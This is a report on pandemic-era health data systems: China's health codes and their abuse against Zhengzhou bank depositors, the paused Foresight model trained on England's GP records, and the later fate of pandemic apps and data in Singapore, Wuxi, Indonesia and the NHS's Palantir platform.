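The sociologist Chuncheng Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 health code users between April and June 2020 for *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021). Liu found that the health code system relied heavily on human work. Housing compounds blocked most of their gates and posted inspectors at the rest. One community worker had to put up iron fences around an old, open-sided estate, and residents jumped over them.

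Inspectors often didn't look closely. A film director who had visited more than ten cities called the code useless in 95% of the places visited. Shops did not want to slow customers down, and some guards waved through neighbours they knew. Users showed old screenshots of green codes, and when cities added a live clock to the screen, someone made an app that imitated it. Liu's interviewees were young, averaging 29, and all but one had always had green codes until then, so the sample probably understates how much trouble a wrong colour caused.

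People could also lose access even if their code was not yellow or red. Hangzhou's system crashed during a morning rush hour in February 2020. A man who left quarantine in Guangzhou with a broken phone and almost no money had to walk more than 20 kilometres to the city centre because he had no code to show. Some local governments ignored the green codes of people from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, and ordered them to spend another two weeks at home.

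Automation later removed some of the guards' discretion. Beijing Municipal Government (2022) announced that passengers could link the Alipay transport code to their health records, so that subway gates would check their status automatically. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned on the social media site Weibo that linking face recognition, health codes and travel history would make it easy for officials to track people. Her comments disappeared from Weibo within 24 hours, according to *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022).

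### Contesting a colour

Anyone who disputed a colour could usually call the city's 12345 hotline or appeal in the app. Shanghai's app showed the reason for a red or yellow code, and users could send in proof such as a hospital discharge certificate. In Guangxi, people from other provinces had to submit a screenshot of their travel record, a negative test and a signed health pledge. Huanqiu reported that Guangxi also let people with yellow codes apply for a temporary green one if they had to go out, for example to see a doctor. In Fujian, someone with a mistaken yellow code could ask the neighbourhood committee to pass the case up to the province or take two tests within three days.

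These channels corrected many errors, but they did not always give reasons. In March 2020, one of Liu's interviewees, a student in Tianjin, found that his code had turned red. An inspector refused to let him into his compound, so he climbed the wall. A hotline worker could file an appeal but couldn't tell him what was wrong. He waited at home, afraid that officials would come to the door and start gossip among the neighbours. The code turned green at two in the morning, and nobody ever explained why.

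Appeals also went to the agencies that ran the system. In Chongqing, a joint team from the data, health, police, telecoms and political-legal departments handled them. The political-legal department handles public order for the Communist Party. Users could reasonably expect this team to fix technical errors, but those whom officials had deliberately marked had nobody independent to appeal to.

### The Zhengzhou bank depositors

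In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. They closed their online services on 18 April, then refused withdrawals at the counter, saying they were helping police investigate a crime linked to a shareholder. Depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money and protest outside the banking regulator.

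In June the depositors' health codes began to turn red. One depositor received a red code on arriving in the city despite a negative test, and another received one without leaving home, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reported that some arrived with green codes, which turned red after officials identified them as depositors.

The first official explanations for the red codes did not hold up. A district epidemic office said that only people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance had received them, but two depositors told the news site Sixth Tone that they had reported on time. Two others said that their codes had turned red while those of relatives travelling with them had not (Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022)). Henan authorities also suggested a database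 glitch.

After the story made national headlines, Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation on 17 June and published their findings five days later. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin, who headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision with a deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng was also a senior official in the Party's political-legal commission, and Zhang led the city's Communist Youth League. They told three others to carry it out: Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, who were responsible for social stability and health code management, and Yang Yaohuan, a deputy manager at the city's big data company.

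The three arranged for depositors' codes to turn red when they scanned a Zhengzhou venue code. The investigators counted 1,317 people with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue code in the city and 871 had scanned one while elsewhere, which was possible because a venue's QR code can be scanned from a picture.

A red code barred its holder from public transport and public places and required quarantine. Depositors with red codes in Zhengzhou could not reach the regulator's office, and those still at home could not travel there. Phoebe Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed some depositors and sent them home. The banks had already frozen the depositors' savings, and the red codes took away their chance to protest.

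The disciplinary authorities removed Feng from Party and government posts. They demoted Zhang Linlin and gave her a serious Party warning. Chen received a serious demerit, and Zhao and Yang each received a demerit. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, said these were internal disciplinary measures and that legal liability was still unsettled. The announcement left out how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers.

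China already had rules against this. In early 2020 the national internet regulator had told authorities to use personal information collected for disease control only for that purpose, and the investigators found that the five officials had violated Henan's own regulations on the code. The health office in Mainz had also handed over a guest list despite a clear ban. But the Zhengzhou officials did not need to persuade another agency, because their own command centre controlled the colours. Its staff could mark a list of people by hand without entering a test result or a contact record. A guard at a station saw the same red screen whether it came from a laboratory result or from Feng's office.

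The false red codes also spread through links between local systems. A woman in Qingdao scanned a Zhengzhou code on 11 June and it turned red. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left the city.

Depositors' codes turned red again in July 2022. Nine depositors from different provinces told Sixth Tone on 8 July that theirs had changed overnight. About 400 depositors were planning to gather in Zhengzhou that day. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, called the Zhengzhou hotline and saw her code turn green within minutes. A man in Shenzhen said officials had taken him to a quarantine centre because his code was red. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade and said it had fixed them by eight that morning (Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022)).

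The bureau may have been telling the truth, and nobody has shown that anyone ordered the July change. But an ordinary fault would be unlikely to single out customers of the same four banks in several provinces. If an upgrade did cause the change, the most likely reason is that the June list was still in the system.

Other accusations have weaker evidence, and no investigation like the one in June has confirmed them. A WeChat post described home buyers in Zhengzhou who received red codes three days after petitioning about stalled building work. Some dissidents said their codes had turned red as they travelled to trials or to petition the authorities.

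### Scoring health and behaviour

Long before Zhengzhou, the 2020 national standards had raised the possibility that health codes could become a general "medical history code" after the pandemic, for use in medical treatment and elderly care.

On 22 May 2020 Sun Yongrong, the director of Hangzhou's health commission, proposed a permanent code that would give every resident a score from 0 to 100 and a colour on a scale from red to green. The score would draw on medical records, check-ups and daily habits. CNN's *With the coronavirus under control, this Chinese city wants to score* (2020) describes the commission's demonstration, in which 15,000 steps in a day would add 5 points and seven and a half hours of sleep would add 1, while five cigarettes would subtract 3 and 200 millilitres of strong liquor would subtract 1.5. Companies could get a group score based partly on how much their employees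 slept and exercised. Sun did not explain how the city would collect the data, whether people would have to take part or what a low score would mean for them.

Sixth Tone's *City’s Plan for Permanent ‘Health Codes’ Sparks Online Backlash* reported that 86% of some 6,600 users in a Weibo poll opposed Hangzhou's plan for a permanent health code. People worried that insurers would exploit the scores and that employers would reject applicants in poor health. Online polls like this attract people who are already angry, so the result can't be generalised to all Hangzhou residents. In July 2020, 5,928 people surveyed by the *People's Daily*, a state newspaper, gave the existing pandemic code an average of 8.49 out of 10. Support for the code as a pandemic measure evidently did not mean support for making it permanent.

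That September, the city of Suzhou added a similar "civility code" for conduct to the city app that held residents' health codes. Everyone started with 1,000 points, with deductions for traffic offences and additions for volunteering, and officials planned to include habits such as sorting rubbish. Liu Weiwen, a city official, told Sixth Tone that a bad score would not affect anybody. However, the city's police had written that the score could serve as a "reference" for future warnings or punishments, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020).

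About 5,000 people in one district had registered for Suzhou's "civility code" when it drew wide criticism online. The city ended the trial after three days and promised that any later version would be voluntary. Ding Jinkun, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on ‘Civility Code’ for Monitoring Residents*, asked what the point of the score was if a low one had no consequences.

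Public anger could stop a scheme, but the health code's format still spread. In July 2021 Hangzhou's traffic police introduced a "traffic safety code" explicitly modelled on it and assigned colours to 8.8 million drivers, as Sheng, Zheng and Shen (2021) reported in the city's *Qianjiang Evening News*. Accidents and serious offences added points, and drivers with 80 or more were coded red. They could move back towards green by taking safety lessons or volunteering. The code was closer to penalty points on a licence than to a movement ban, and it used road records rather than medical ones.

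### Quarantine apps and wristbands

Other governments mostly built narrower tools to check whether people already under a quarantine order were staying at home. Poland's app asked people for a selfie at unannounced times and checked their location. Hong Kong gave arriving travellers wristbands that worked with a phone app. In both places officials decided who had to quarantine and the technology only monitored compliance, whereas the Chinese code also determined whether each user had to quarantine.

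A monitoring tool can record a flat battery or a lost signal as a breach. China's health code had the same weakness, and Liu's interviewees described guards turning them away when their phones died. By July 2022 Hong Kong was considering its own colour code, and some residents feared the authorities would misuse it as mainland officials had (Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Covid-19 health code system* (2022)).

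### Did the codes reduce infection?

The argument for health codes in early 2020 was that they offered an alternative to locking down whole cities. People can spread the virus before they have symptoms, and tests were scarce. A system that identified the people most likely to be infected would let everyone else go back to work. By 24 February 2020, 98.2% of the codes issued in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, were green, according to figures from the province.

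The most substantial evidence that health codes worked comes from *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic* (Xiao, 2021). Cities launched their codes on different dates between 9 February and the end of March 2020, so Xiao could compare cities with a code to cities still without one, in a sample of 322. Infection growth followed similar paths in both groups before launch. About two weeks after launch, it fell by around 70% in the cities with codes and stayed low. After four weeks, these cities also had 24% more nitrogen dioxide pollution, which Xiao used as a sign that factories and traffic were recovering.

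Xiao also measured how much infected arrivals from the worst-hit cities increased local cases. Without a code, a 1% rise in infected arrivals led to about 0.08% more local cases seven to ten days later. With a code, the increase was about 0.04%, which suggests that the codes screened out roughly half of the imported risk.

Cities may have launched codes at the same time as other measures, or when their outbreaks were already fading. To account for this, Xiao controlled for how much people moved around and for each city's official emergency level. He also predicted launch dates from how widely residents had used digital finance in 2018, and got similar results. These careful checks don't remove the doubt entirely, because cities with more digital finance are probably also richer and better run, which could have helped them against the virus. All the data come from the last weeks of the first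 wave, so they are weak evidence of the codes' value against Omicron in 2022, when the Zhengzhou officials misused them.

Xiao then put these estimates into a standard epidemic model, in which the codes saved about 200,000 lives and 0.5% of China's economic output in 2020. They had this effect even though they detected only 53% of infections and about 10% of people did not use them, so fewer than half of infected people would have received a warning colour.

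Xiao also used the model to simulate an app that warned users privately, without showing their colours to the state, and let them decide what to do. Xiao assumed that 40% of those warned would stay at home. Deaths were 16,000 higher than under the health code, but the private app still saved more than nine-tenths as many lives. It lost about 65% of the economic benefit because businesses could no longer tell who was safe to admit.

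That comparison favors the private app because it assumes that as many people would install it. So many Chinese people had the code largely because of checkpoints. When Xiao lowered the assumed share of users to 20%, estimated deaths rose by 64,000. American contact-tracing apps, which were voluntary, reached 10% to 30% of the population.

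## Training an AI model on England's pandemic GP records

Foresight is an AI model that researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London built to predict the next events in a patient's medical history. They trained it on records from across England, including GDPPR, the extract of family-doctor records that the health service began collecting in May 2020. NHS England halted the work at the start of June 2025, after doctors' leaders complained that they had not known about it. The researchers were not interested in any particular person, unlike the police in Perth or the officials in Zhengzhou. The dispute is about whether training a general model still counted as COVID-19 research, and who should have decided that.

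### The terms of the GP collection

GP practices were legally required to supply the records, so their main protection was the limit on later use. The COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020 tied the collection to the pandemic. In July 2025 the campaign group medConfidential described the other controls in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*. NHS England's published procedure promised an extra review of any application that involved GP data. The Profession Advisory Group, which carries out that review, has members from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), along with NHS England's Caldicott Guardian, who is responsible for keeping patient information confidential.

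Patients had little say in whether their records were used. The extract left out those who had told their GP not to share them. England also has a national opt-out from the use of confidential data for research and planning, but NHS England did not apply it to pandemic work. medConfidential accepts that this exception was legitimate but argues that NHS England had no ground for ignoring the opt-out if Foresight was not pandemic work.

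medConfidential calls GDPPR the entire coded GP history of each patient. That is a slight exaggeration, because the extract is limited to codes that counted as relevant, but no other GP dataset in England offered researchers as much. The government had tried to set up a similar collection for general research and planning in 2021, and it collapsed within weeks of its launch. In 2024 a government-commissioned review named a central system for research on GP data as England's top data priority, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Researchers who wanted GP records for the whole country therefore had a strong reason to fit their work under the COVID-19 heading.

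### From a 2020 approval to a 2023 model

Foresight relied on the agreement from the first months of the pandemic. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that acts as the national institute for health data science, applied for it. The BHF Data Science Centre, which ran the work, is legally part of HDR UK. The application covered research on COVID-19 and diseases of the heart and circulation by a consortium of universities. NHS Digital's independent advisers first discussed it on 28 May 2020, and the Profession Advisory Group considered it on 24 June 2020 and again on 28 July 2021. medConfidential counts 49 linked datasets in the agreement's register entry.

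The consortium then ran many separate studies under the agreement. Under HDR UK's working rules, researchers sent a proposal to the centre's own Approvals and Oversight Board, which could approve it, approve it with conditions or turn it down. A decision took about a month on average. The centre then put the project's title and a plain-English summary on its website. Members of the public helped review proposals, and the launch publicity for Foresight quoted one who had taken part in approving it.

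Foresight entered this system in 2023 as project CCU078. NHS England kept bringing the umbrella agreement to its advisers, for example when new organisations joined the consortium. medConfidential searched the minutes of those meetings and found no mention of an AI model. As late as February 2024, the minutes still referred to the Profession Advisory Group's discussions of 2020 and 2021, which predated the project.

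NHS England told Digital Health that the project ran under a data sharing agreement the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The doctors said they had not known that anyone was training an AI model on the data. Both statements can be true, because the doctors' representatives reviewed an agreement for research on heart disease and COVID-19 before HDR UK's board placed a new kind of project under it.

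Some of medConfidential's other arguments about the approval are less convincing. It argues that no separate projects should have existed because the register entry forbade sub-licensing. But sub-licensing normally means passing data to an organisation outside the agreement, and the consortium's universities were already inside it. medConfidential also suggests that HDR UK's procedure should have ended with the emergency notice on sharing patient information, which it says expired in 2023. But the notice expired in 2022, and GDPPR did not depend on it. The expiry does weaken the case for a fast-track procedure, since by 2023 nobody needed answers within days.

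### How Foresight works

Foresight is a health-record foundation model, a large AI model trained on many patients' histories to predict the next medical events. It has the same basic design as the language model behind a chatbot, which reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Foresight's tokens stand for entries in a patient's record, in date order.

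For example, a patient's history might contain a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a first prescription for metformin, a positive COVID-19 test and a hospital admission for pneumonia. The diagnosis and prescription would come from GP records, the test from laboratory data and the admission from hospital data. A code that replaces the patient's NHS number would link them. During training, the model uses the first entry to assign a probability to every possible second entry. The training process then adjusts the model to make the real second entry more likely, and moves on to the third.

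For a history of events x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the model learns the probability of each next event given everything before it, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, … xₜ). Its penalty for each guess is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the model gave the pneumonia admission a 1% chance, the penalty is about 4.6, and if it gave a 20% chance, the penalty is about 1.6. Training lowers the average penalty over billions of guesses.

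To predict further ahead, researchers usually have this kind of model extend a patient's history one event at a time, and repeat the process many times. If 30 out of 1,000 simulated futures contain a heart attack, the estimated risk is 3%. The same simulations also provide estimates for stroke, dementia or any other coded event, so researchers don't have to choose the outcome before training.

QCovid, the formula used in shielding decisions, estimated only a few named COVID-19 outcomes, so anyone reading it could see its purpose. A model trained to predict the next event in a patient's record learns about every condition in its data, so its purpose isn't clear until someone uses it to make a particular prediction.

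Several research groups had already built similar models, including BEHRT, Med-BERT, TransformEHR and ETHOS (Real World Data Science, 2025). Real World Data Science also mentions a Microsoft preprint reporting that such models improve predictably with scale, as language models do. The first version of Foresight used records from hospital patients (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2024, *Foresight*). The researchers tried it at two London health trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, and it could forecast new diagnoses, symptoms and medicines. ZME Science puts the model's training data at 1.5 million records.

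The national version is much larger. According to ZME Science, the team based it on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had made openly available, and trained it on eight national datasets. Becaris Publishing reports that these datasets held more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including GP consultations, though the team has also given a figure of about 8 billion.

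All the work took place in NHS England's secure data environment, a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse records without taking copies away. The project installed the environment's first cluster of the graphics processors that large AI models need, with support from Amazon Web Services and the data company Databricks. The researchers say the companies could not see the data or the model and had no influence over the research questions.

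Sources give different figures for how many people's records went into the model. Most say 57 million, a rounded figure for the population whose data the environment holds. This number comes from the launch publicity. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), the research centre that published one version of that publicity, describes it as the number of people living in England. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, an article mostly about a planned survey of teenagers, gives 55 million. That figure probably comes from the team's 2026 preprint, which the article discusses at length. Researchers usually drop some records before training, such as those missing an age or sex, so a shortfall of 2 million would be unremarkable.

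### The announcement and the pause

The universities and their funders announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. They said it would predict outcomes such as hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses for groups of patients across England. According to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the aim was to act earlier and move towards more preventive care. Two cabinet ministers gave supportive quotes.

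Chris Tomlinson, one of the UCL researchers, said that national data let the model represent minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. This is the best scientific reason for using everyone's records, because a study limited to people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 would include very few patients with any particular rare disease.

NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, which gives independent advice on who may use the data NHS England holds, heard about the project at a meeting eight days after the announcement. The minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), are dated 15 May. According to medConfidential, they record NHS England's confirmation that the project was "novel", and NHS England did not publish them until early June.

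By then, the joint committee on GP computer systems run by the BMA and the RCGP had asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner and to stop processing data in the model until the facts were clear. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee for England, said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, told Pulse she wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

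NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, but did not concede any fault. Its spokesperson told Digital Health that approved researchers had done the work inside the secure environment, and that results could leave only after a member of NHS staff had checked that they could not be used to identify a patient.

NHS England's minutes show that the advisers returned to the subject on 5 June, when Michael Chapman, who represents NHS England's data and analytics staff on the group, presented an update. According to medConfidential's complaint, the minutes record that NHS England suspended Foresight during the investigation and permanently ended the arrangement under which HDR UK's board approved projects. New projects would have to go through the advisory group, like those of other applicants.

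On 12 June the group considered the projects that HDR UK's board had approved but that had not yet started (item 5.1 in NHS England's minutes). According to medConfidential, the group declined to support most of them. This is the most informative evidence about HDR UK's procedure, because two sets of reviewers reached different conclusions about the same proposals. Foresight was not among those projects, so this does not show what the group would have said about it.

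Eight projects later went through the normal process, most after improvements. medConfidential quotes the group's advice that published results "would need to flow from COVID-19 purposes" and that each application should be transparent about the creation of any data models. The group also asked NHS England to check that any later changes to the projects stayed within the 2020 directions. Advice like this would have been useful in 2023, when Foresight was at the same stage.

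NHS England said little more about Foresight in public. On 7 August its information risk representative gave the advisers a spoken update in a confidential session and promised to share any further news, according to NHS England (2025).

### The complaints and the regulator's conclusion

The ICO was already looking into a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential sent its own on 6 July 2025. medConfidential mainly alleged that HDR UK had acted as a data controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how personal data are used, although the register did not name it as one. If so, HDR UK had been making decisions about patients' records that were NHS England's to make. medConfidential also asked for an audit of the consortium's other projects, of which there were more than 100 by its count.

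The ICO does not seem to have published its findings. Its disclosure log, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that in September 2025 it answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the correspondence. The outcome is known mainly through medConfidential, which was a party to the dispute.

According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint no longer had a basis. The ICO also accepted NHS England's position that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, which medConfidential says rested on HDR UK's own assurances. But medConfidential reports that the ICO found HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. These findings are compatible because a project can have a lawful purpose and still miss a required review.

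medConfidential disagrees with the findings on the controller and on the purpose, so it had no reason to invent them, and they are probably accurate. Its report that the rules were broken deserves more caution, because that finding favours its own case. NHS England's decision to abolish the approval procedure gives it some support. medConfidential mentions no penalty and complains that HDR UK has faced no consequences.

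medConfidential believes that a preprint from the project team, posted in August 2026, undermines the finding about who was in control. It cites a line telling people who want the data to contact the BHF Data Science Centre, and a statement that one of the authors "coordinated approvals". Neither line proves much. A contact address may belong to whoever handles the enquiries, and someone can coordinate approvals that others give. HDR UK's own working rules are better evidence, because under them its board decided which projects went ahead. Even so, NHS England would have remained a controller, because it held the data, ran the environment and could stop the work, as it did.

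### Whether the project is still paused

Foresight has not restarted. NHS England's page about it describes the project as "currently paused", and medConfidential still described it as paused after the preprint appeared. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval through the normal process. This is strange if the researchers want to resume, since eight other projects were approved that way.

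medConfidential says that HDR UK applied to move its processing of the data to a smaller secure environment in Wales. Directions issued in 2026 widened the permitted uses of GDPPR for studies whose participants have agreed to take part, which would not obviously cover a model trained on the whole population.

### Was it COVID-19 research?

The pilot was restricted to COVID-19 research from the start. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* reported the restriction the day after the announcement, weeks before the pause. This contradicts medConfidential's claim that the research team and its press office hastily added the caveat after the scandal broke. medConfidential's criticism that the publicity gave the restriction little prominence is better supported, since the main announcement discussed heart attacks and preventive care for the whole country.

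In a preprint passage quoted by medConfidential, the team reports training several versions of its model, Foresight-E, including one on the full training dataset. It then generated predictions for "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" in patients whose records were held back for testing. A direct outcome might be admission to hospital with the virus. Indirect outcomes could include almost any illness since 2020, because the pandemic delayed operations, cancer checks and routine appointments for millions of people who never caught COVID-19.

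A reasonable case for this breadth is that a health service planning its recovery needs to know how the pandemic changed the risk of other diseases, which it can't learn by studying infections alone. NHS England's page similarly describes the purpose as helping clinicians and planners predict health outcomes following the pandemic.

The team asked COVID-19 questions, but the model had already been trained on billions of events, most of them unrelated to the virus. It can be used to answer questions about any of them, and the launch publicity advertised that ability. ZME Science reported that the researchers planned to test its predictions on more than 1,000 conditions. If training on everything counts as COVID-19 research because the first questions are about COVID-19, the limit in the 2020 directions excludes almost nothing. The doctors and medConfidential have the stronger argument, and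 the ICO's reported acceptance of the COVID-19 label doesn't refute it, at least if the ICO relied on assurances from those who had approved the project.

That would not automatically make the training unlawful under the general rule of purpose limitation, which treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. The stricter promise came from the directions and from what GPs had been told. medConfidential therefore also relies on the duty to be transparent and on the NHS confidentiality principle of "no surprises" for patients. The BMA and the RCGP both said they had not known about the training, and patients had even less chance of knowing.

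### Was it personal data?

The launch publicity was careless about this. The British Heart Foundation, the charity that funds the data centre, wrote that personal information "has been stripped away" from the records. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the data anonymised. The researchers used the vaguer term "de-identified".

medConfidential explains what had actually been removed. NHS England replaces the name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code and leaves the other fields as they were. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. The dates of her births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find her row and read everything else in her history.

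NHS England's register nevertheless described many such datasets as anonymised in line with an ICO code of practice. medConfidential points out that the code dates from 2012 and was written under an earlier data protection act. It is right that the records remain personal data in NHS England's hands, because NHS England holds the key to the coded identifiers. According to medConfidential, the ICO, HDR UK and the preprint team now all agree that the records are personal data.

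It is less clear whether the records were also personal data in the researchers' hands, since the researchers worked under a contract and without the key. The answer makes little difference here. If NHS England was the controller, as the ICO reportedly found, it owed patients a lawful purpose and a clear explanation either way. The project wasn't unlawful just because the records were personal data, since the law allows research on such data, but NHS England could not avoid the rules by calling the data de-identified.

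### Did anything leave the environment?

Both sides agree that nothing left NHS England's system. In its complaint, medConfidential accepted that the model was still in "a locked folder" there. It also said the project could have been done safely under the agreed procedures, so it does not object to every model of this kind. According to the preprint, the researchers had not yet asked to export even their summary results when NHS England cut off access.

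This answers the fear that patients' records might have reached a technology company or the open internet. It has no bearing on whether the training fell within the permitted purpose, because data can be used for other purposes even inside a secure environment. According to medConfidential, the team had also not assessed how to prove that the model contained no patient details, which it would need to do before anyone could use the model outside that environment.

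NHS England wrote on its page that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and medConfidential asks how anyone could know that if no checked result had left the system. Results had been published for the earlier London hospital version, and most of the launch publicity described only what the model "could" do, but "demonstrates" was too strong a word for the national model. Its accuracy figures remain inside the environment, so outsiders can't tell whether training on the whole population made its predictions any better than the London version's.

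medConfidential also makes accusations about the preprint that don't hold up as well. It says that the authors want to put the model into live use without regulatory oversight. The closing passage that it quotes calls for rigorous evaluation in clinical settings "to generate evidence for regulatory approval", which is close to the opposite. It also finds it suspicious that the preprint's list of datasets omits a special COVID-19 dataset on ethnicity, although the authors stress how representative their data are. GDPPR has its own field for ethnicity, so the model could have learned from that. medConfidential's point that the special dataset was more accurate is fair, but it is a criticism of the method, and nothing in the list suggests that the team used data it did not declare.

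## What became of the data and systems after the emergency

The Foresight team could train its model on pandemic GP records because NHS England still held them years after the first lockdown. By then, other governments had deleted some of their records or made emergency apps and databases permanent. In February 2026, England's Health Secretary gave the GP records a second legal purpose.

### Deletion in Singapore and Wuxi

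Singapore shut down TraceTogether and the SafeEntry check-in system in February 2023, ten months after it stopped requiring them at most venues. The health ministry announced that it had deleted all identifiable data from its servers, and invited people to uninstall the app and return their tokens for recycling. However, it kept the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case, the use of which had caused the scandal, indefinitely in case of later legal proceedings.

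The deletion duty and criminal penalties in the 2021 law make the ministry's statement somewhat more credible, though the duty did not cover de-identified data. Users could see that the app was gone from their phones, but they could not inspect the ministry's servers and backups or check whether another agency had kept a copy.

In March 2023, police in Wuxi, a Chinese city of more than seven million people near Shanghai, announced that the city had destroyed more than a billion items of personal data collected for pandemic control. The city also closed more than 40 pandemic apps and services. Officials said they wanted to protect privacy and prevent leaks, and they invited an outside auditor and a notary to witness the destruction.

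That is more than Singapore offered, but witnesses of this kind can only confirm that officials erased the files they were shown, not that no other copy exists. Health codes had drawn on other bodies' records and passed data between cities, and Wuxi could delete only the data it held. To check the claim properly, an outsider would need a list of every body that had received the data, and the city published no such list.

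### Indonesia's PeduliLindungi becomes SATUSEHAT

Indonesia launched PeduliLindungi in 2020 as a contact-tracing app. In 2021 the government began requiring people to scan a code with it to enter shopping centres or board a plane, and the app showed guards each person's vaccination status. On 1 March 2023 the health ministry turned it into SATUSEHAT Mobile, a general health app whose name means "one health". People who updated the app kept their accounts and vaccination certificates.

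The new app is the public-facing part of a much larger system, also called SATUSEHAT, that the ministry uses to link records from hospitals, clinics, laboratories and pharmacies. A 2022 regulation ordered health facilities to keep electronic records and connect them to the ministry's platform. The ministry has since used SATUSEHAT to offer free health checks, and in August 2024, during an mpox outbreak, it required arriving travellers to fill in a SATUSEHAT health form.

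There were strong practical reasons to turn PeduliLindungi, Indonesia's COVID-19 app, into a health record. Patient records were scattered over thousands of facilities, and tens of millions of people already had the app on their phones. Building a health record from nothing would have cost more and reached fewer people. But people had installed the app because they needed it to enter malls, which is weak evidence that they wanted a lifelong account with the health ministry. Indonesia had no general data protection law until October 2022, and that law gave organisations two years to comply, so the ministry made the conversion before the law's duties fully applied.

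Singapore and Indonesia each began with a Bluetooth app that later became an entry pass. After a dispute over police access to the data, Singapore passed a law that provided for the programme's end. Indonesia made no comparable commitment, so its health ministry was free to build on the app.

### From the COVID-19 Data Store to the Federated Data Platform

In March 2020 the English health service gave Palantir, an American data company that the CIA once helped to fund, an emergency contract to help run a new COVID-19 Data Store. The initial price was £1. The store combined information such as hospital occupancy, emergency calls and test results so managers could see where beds and equipment were running short. Officials promised to destroy the data or return them to the health service when the emergency ended.

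Palantir had been courting NHS chiefs since the summer of 2019, according to internal government documents cited in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021). By February 2021 its £1 contract had grown into a £23 million deal.

In November 2023 NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir to build a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform (FDP), for up to £330 million over seven years. It uses the same Palantir software as the Data Store. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, describes the FDP as a layer on top of existing databases that lets staff see their data together, for example to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. Each hospital trust or regional health board has its own version and controls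 the data in it. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before sending it data. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, 168 trusts and 24 clusters of regional boards have signed up.

The 2020 promise covered the data but did not stop the supplier and its software from staying. The supplier and software passed most directly from the emergency into the permanent system. NHS England and Palantir say the company won the 2023 contract in an open competition with safeguards against dependence on one supplier. The competition was open, but Palantir was the only bidder that had spent three years running the health service's national data store.

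Patients have less say over how their data is used on the platform than in research. The minister Zubir Ahmed told parliament in April 2026 that the national opt-out did not currently apply to the platform, according to Parallel Parliament. He said this was because of the kinds of products on it, and that no ministerial direction had disabled the opt-out.

NHS England has also been slow to explain who can see the data. In May, *Palantir to be granted 'unlimited access' to NHS patient data* (Digital Health News, 2026) reported that NHS England planned to give staff of Palantir and other outside companies administrator roles with broad access to identifiable records, instead of approving access case by case as before. The NHS and Palantir said that strict controls remained. According to *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026), NHS England admitted in July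 that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable data. The headline's "hid" implies intent, which NHS England did not admit. Either way, the paperwork would have given patients who read it the wrong idea about who could see their data.

### Palantir's lobbying for GP records

When NHS England set up the Federated Data Platform (FDP), ministers told parliament that it would not include GP data. On 9 November 2026 the Guardian reported that Palantir had privately lobbied a minister to change this. The campaign group Foxglove had obtained WhatsApp messages showing the lobbying, and Campbell (2026) described them the next day in *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*.

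In February 2026 a Palantir executive, whose name officials blacked out, sent Ahmed a briefing note by WhatsApp. The note called the logic of joining up GP and hospital data "unarguable" and said the platform's software was ideal for it. It conceded that "the politics is not straightforward", because the previous government had ruled GP data out, and advised the minister to "get ahead of and explain" the change before opponents could exploit it. The executive also repeatedly asked Ahmed for meetings.

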